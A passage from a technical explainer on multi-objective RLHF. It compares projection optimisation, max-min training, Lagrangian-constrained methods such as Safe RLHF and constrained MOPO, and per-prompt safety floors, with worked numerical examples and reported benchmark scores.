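The statistician David Blackwell proved the original result of this kind, known as approachability, in 1956. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that his guarantee does not fully carry over to language models, because it assumes a convex target and an exact best response in every round. Power means satisfy the convexity assumption, but PPO only approximates the best policy, so its response is not exact.

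Xiong and Singh's offline theorem allows for targets out of reach and for rewards learned from limited data. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it has the form

D(trained policy) ≤ D(best policy) + C₁/√T + C₂/√M

where D is the distance to W, T is the number of rounds and M is the number of preference pairs per objective. The term with T is the error from stopping the loop early. The term with M is the error from learning the rewards from a finite dataset, and C₂ grows when the data cover some objective poorly. Neither error makes up for the other: a thousand rounds on a small dataset give a precise answer to the wrong problem. For online training, where new comparisons arrive between rounds, Xiong and Singh prove that regret is sublinear, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero.

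The averaged scores correspond to a policy that picks one of the rounds' policies at random for each prompt. This mixture scores at least as high as the average, because its KL divergence from the reference is no larger than the average divergence of the policies in it. After two rounds in the example, the average is (0.98, 1.00) and the mixture scores (1.06, 1.08). The gap arises because the two policies differ from the reference in opposite directions, and most of that difference cancels when they are mixed.

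### What the changing directions find

The policy that maximises a power mean is also the best policy for some weighted sum, even though a power mean is not itself a weighted sum. This follows from the convexity result in the previous section. Projection optimisation finds the right weights from the goal alone, so the developer doesn't have to search for them by trial and error.

The method can't reach anything that weighted sums miss. In the version of the locked-car example where the locksmith answer scores only 0.9 on both objectives, the method with no KL penalty would approach the even mixture of full instructions and refusals, which averages (1, 1). It would not recommend a locksmith in any round, because no weights make that answer the best.

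The choice of c also matters, because the achievable point closest to a distant target may not maximise the power mean. Suppose the best achievable scores lie on the line z_1 + 2z_2 = 3. The lower of the two scores is then at most 1, at (1, 1). With c = 2, the achievable point nearest to the corner (2, 2) is (1.4, 0.8), where the lower score is 0.8. With c = 1.1 the nearest point is (1.04, 0.98), and with c = 1 it is (1, 1). The locked-car example avoids this problem only because its two objectives are symmetrical.

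Setting the target c just above what is achievable fixes the distortion but makes the directions sensitive to measurement error. If the true gap is (1, 1) and one score is off by 0.1, the larger weight in the next direction is 0.52 instead of 0.50. If the true gap is (0.1, 0.1), the same error raises that weight to 0.67 or 1, depending on the error's sign. A developer might therefore start with a high target, lower it as the scores settle, and use more samples towards the end.

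### Training for the worst objective directly

Max-min training, which Chakraborty and colleagues introduced for RLHF in 2024, aims at the p = −∞ goal without a target set. *MPO* (2025) describes the method as optimising the worst-case reward so that no group's preferences are neglected. Its connection with weighted sums is again exact. A weighted average of a policy's scores is at least as high as its lowest score. So for any weights, the highest weighted average that any policy achieves is at least as high as the highest minimum score that any policy achieves. By the minimax theorem, the two are equal at the least favourable weights.

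In the locked-car example with β = 0.5, the best weighted score after the penalty is 1.55 when one objective has all the weight, 1.16 at weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and 1.08 at equal weights. The lowest of these, 1.08, is also the best score any policy can achieve on its lowest-scoring objective. Max-min training can therefore shift weight to whichever objective currently has the lowest score, much as projection optimisation does when the target is a corner.

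Max-min training updates the language model on the chosen goal, so a developer who changes the goal has to train the model again. Xiong and Singh make this objection to the earlier reward-based approach to nonlinear goals. Their own method can reuse the single-objective policies for every p, α and c.

### Several groups with different weights

Users rarely agree on α. Xiong and Singh give each group n its own weights, and therefore its own target set W_n, and consider two ways of serving the groups together.

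The consensus version looks for scores that satisfy everyone. Its target is the overlap of all the sets W_n, which is convex because each of them is, so the loop runs as before. The aggregate version instead combines the groups' distances to their own targets into one total and minimises that. With squared distances and a weight ζ_n for each group, the next direction is the weighted sum of the groups' gaps:

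direction ∝ Σ_n ζ_n·(nearest point of W_n − current average)

Suppose one group weights helpfulness and harmlessness at (0.8, 0.2), another weights them at (0.2, 0.8), and each wants a weighted sum of at least 1.2. The region where both targets are met has its corner at (1.2, 1.2). From the two-round average of (0.98, 1.00), the consensus version gives the direction (0.52, 0.48). If the first group has nine times as many users and the developer weights the groups by size, the aggregate version gives (0.74, 0.26).

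The consensus version ignores group size, so a small group with an ambitious target can determine the direction for everyone. The aggregate version can leave a small group far from its target if helping it would hurt the majority more. In both versions, a higher c gives a group more influence, so choosing c is a matter of fairness between groups as well as tuning. Xiong and Singh's method estimates α for each group from what annotators mention, but it doesn't provide the level that a target also needs.

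### The experiments with Llama 2

In experiments with Llama 2 7B, Xiong and Singh ran a practical version of the algorithm for seven rounds. In each round, they used multi-objective decoding to combine separately trained policies for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour according to the current direction, then estimated the reward vector from 100 samples. Trying a new goal therefore took about 700 samples and no further training, whereas max-min training requires a full reinforcement-learning run for each new goal.

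This practical version averages the directions, whereas the algorithm in the theorems averages the reward vectors from all rounds. Both can settle at the same point, because either algorithm stops if it reaches a direction that leads back to itself. In the worked example, averaging the first two directions gives (0.49, 0.51), which is very close to the ideal. Averaging directions also yields one set of weights to decode with, instead of a random choice among seven policies.

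But the practical version relies on the KL penalty to make the policy change gradually with the direction. Without a penalty, and with the locksmith answer at 0.9, every direction except equal weights leads to a policy that always gives full instructions or always refuses. Averaging the rounds' policies would produce the mixture that scores (1, 1), but no average of directions would. A weak penalty causes a milder form of the same problem. The convergence theorems do not cover the practical version, and even if they did, seven rounds would give little assurance, since R/√7 is still 38% of R.

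Projection optimisation had the best score in most of the reported comparisons. Multi-objective decoding with fixed weights beat it once, and max-min training beat it four times. One of those four comparisons was on harmlessness and humour, where the lower of the two scores was 1.146 for max-min training and 1.097 for projection optimisation. Xiong and Singh's summary of the results gives their own method the advantage in that comparison, which is inconsistent with these scores.

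Differences this small may be noise. If a reward has a standard deviation of 1 across responses, the average of 100 samples has a standard error of 0.1, twice the gap of 0.049. Reliably detecting a gap that small would take more than 3,000 samples per method. The same uncertainty applies to narrow wins and to the loop's choice of each direction, which is based on such an estimate.

Two of the baselines also optimise for something other than what the scores measure. Multi-objective decoding on its own maximises a weighted sum, so a lower power mean does not show that it failed at its task. The comparison still shows that changing the direction is useful if a developer wants a power mean. A more demanding baseline would decode at a grid of fixed directions and keep the one with the best power mean. With two objectives and seven directions, it would use as many samples as the loop. The loop's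 advantage should grow with the number of objectives, because the grid quickly becomes very large, but the experiments use at most three.

Max-min training's good results are unsurprising, because it adjusts the model's parameters for the exact goal. Projection optimisation mixes fixed policies one token at a time, which is itself an approximation. Losing 0.05 on the worst objective may be acceptable if it avoids a training run.

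### Choosing among power means

The exponent p is as hard to choose as a weight. Nobody has an intuition for whether helpfulness and harmlessness should combine at p = 0.5 or p = −1, yet the lopsided policy in the first table wins at one value and loses at the other. *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models* (Shapira, Xiong and Singh) describes follow-up work on this problem, including a project that estimates how many of people's past choices are needed to learn a power mean and its weights.

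Another method builds a small portfolio of policies that includes a close-to-optimal policy for every aggregation rule in a wide range. Decision-makers can then compare how a few models behave without committing to one value of p in advance. PALM, the method of Kim, Moondra and colleagues, does something similar for different weights in a linear sum.

Shapira and colleagues also describe learning a collection of reward functions instead of a single combined reward. The method uses ordinary comparisons and doesn't need to know which annotator belongs to which group. The collection should satisfy pairwise calibration, which means that if 60% of annotators prefer one response to another, 60% of the reward functions should score it higher. Each reward function then yields its own policy, and a system can show users several answers when opinion is divided.

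### Floors and multipliers

Finding the most helpful policy that meets a minimum standard of harmlessness is a constrained problem. The developer maximises one primary objective and sets a floor under each of the others. The p = −∞ target is a special case in which every objective has the same floor, c. But projection optimisation stops once it reaches the target, while a constrained method keeps improving the primary objective after the floors are met.

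The usual technique gives each floor a multiplier λ. For one secondary objective with floor b, training maximises

E[r_1] + λ·(E[r_2] − b) − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

For a fixed λ, the term λ·b is a constant, so this is ordinary training with the direction (1, λ). The algorithm then adjusts the multiplier, where s is the step size:

λ ← max(0, λ + s·(b − E[r_2]))

λ rises when the policy is below the floor and falls when it is above. If the policy meets the floor even at λ = 0, the floor has no effect.

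In the original locked-car example with β = 0.5, suppose average harmlessness must be at least 1, and take s = 1:

| λ | Average harmlessness | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | about 0 |

The multiplier settles at 0.89, with an average helpfulness of 1.20. Rescaled to add up to one, the weights are 0.53 for helpfulness and 0.47 for harmlessness, with an effective β of 0.26. The developer did not have to choose these numbers. If someone retrained the harmlessness model on a different scale, the floor would need converting to the new units, but if only the helpfulness rewards changed, the multiplier would adjust on its own. The multiplier is also the rate at which raising the floor reduces helpfulness, net of the KL penalty, so raising the floor by 0.01 would reduce it by about 0.009.

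Safe RLHF (2023) is an early example for language models. According to Li and colleagues, it trains separate models for reward and safety, then uses PPO with a multiplier of this kind.

### The other method called MOPO

Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, introduced a constrained method that learns from stored comparisons without fitting rewards. They abbreviate it MOPO, the same name that Xiong and Singh use for projection optimisation. Agnihotri's doctoral thesis of December 2025, *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, gives a full account of it. The problem is

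maximise P_1(π) − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to P_k(π) ≥ b_k for every other objective k

where P_k(π) is the chance that the policy's response beats one from a fixed comparison policy on objective k. A floor of 0.6 therefore means winning 60% of comparisons, which is much easier to interpret than 0.6 units of a fitted reward.

For given multipliers, the best policy is

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp((P_1(y) + Σ_k λ_k P_k(y))/β)

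with P_k(y) now the chance that the single response y wins. This is the familiar optimum for a direction of (1, λ_2, …, λ_m), with win rates in the place of rewards. The algorithm alternates between adjusting the multipliers and training the model to reproduce stored responses, each weighted by how much more likely the formula makes it than the reference policy does.

When win rates are estimated from limited data, a policy can appear to meet a floor that it misses. The method therefore applies each floor to a pessimistic estimate. It reweights the stored data to make the objective look as bad as possible, within a limit on how far the reweighted data may diverge from the original. This resembles the pessimism in MOP but applies only to the constrained objectives. According to the thesis, an error in the primary objective matters less as long as the estimates still rank responses correctly.

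Suitable values for the floors b_k are hard to know in advance, so the practical version of the algorithm resets each floor at regular intervals to a fraction of the level that a recent policy achieved. That recent policy also becomes the new reference policy. With a fraction of 0.9, a policy that wins 60% of comparisons gets a floor of 54%. If it falls to that floor, the next floor is about 49%. Such floors slow a decline but don't guarantee a minimum, so a developer with a firm safety standard would have to keep b_k fixed.

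The thesis argues for constraints partly by claiming that methods based on a single combined reward can't recover the Pareto front. One of its two synthetic examples has outputs y between 0 and 1 and, for a prompt x = 0, rewards of y² and −log(1 + y). Maximising a weighted sum always gives y = 0 or y = 1, while a constraint can give y = 0.5, which scores (0.25, −0.41). But a policy that picks y = 1 a quarter of the time and y = 0 otherwise averages (0.25, −0.17), so the constrained choice is not on the front once policies can randomise. The example constrains each output, whereas the language-model method constrains averages, and its optimum also maximises a weighted sum. The method's advantage is that a developer specifies minimum average rewards instead of weights.

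On three objectives, with the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr-7b-beta, the thesis reports these normalised rewards:

| Objective | Rewards-in-Context | PARM | MODPO | Constrained MOPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.39 |
| Humour | 0.15 | 0.17 | −0.09 | 0.22 |
| Harmlessness | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

PARM is a single model that covers all the objectives and takes the user's weights as input. It did better than constrained MOPO on harmlessness and worse on the other two objectives. In tests on pairs of objectives with five base models, constrained MOPO was usually level with or ahead of the other methods. PARM was slightly ahead in a few cases, such as helpfulness on Mistral-7B (0.48 against 0.45), but these differences were about as large as the variation between runs. The scores do not show whether each policy met its floors. A separate test with limits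 on response length did measure whether the limits were met, and the average length fell within the required range every time.

### Floors on averages, prompts and responses

An average can meet a floor while many individual answers miss it. Peng, Guo and colleagues call this safety compensation in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. Suppose two kinds of prompt are equally common, and the policy averages 1.8 on harmlessness for one and 0.2 for the other. The overall average of 1.0 satisfies a floor of 1, because excessive caution on the first kind offsets dangerous answers to the second. Peng and colleagues instead penalise the shortfall on each prompt, which is 0 for the first kind and 0.8 for the second, so extra safety on one prompt cannot offset a shortfall on another. Projection optimisation shares this weakness with other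 methods that use averages, because its reward vector is averaged over all prompts.

A developer can also apply the power mean to each response before averaging. *GTAlign* (2025) does this with a Cobb–Douglas reward, a product of powers that corresponds to the limit of the power mean as p approaches 0. Its two objectives are the user's welfare and a welfare score for the model. Of the four reward designs tested in reinforcement learning, including a linear sum, this one gave the highest combined welfare, with an average improvement of 7.2%. It also did better on Pareto dominance and coverage in most settings.

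In the locked-car example with the locksmith answer at 0.9, a geometric mean gives each of the three responses a score equal to the smaller of its two rewards, so training on it would also favour the locksmith answer. However, changing p then requires another training run, and the exact product formula can't produce the result from the single-objective policies because it holds only for weighted sums of rewards.
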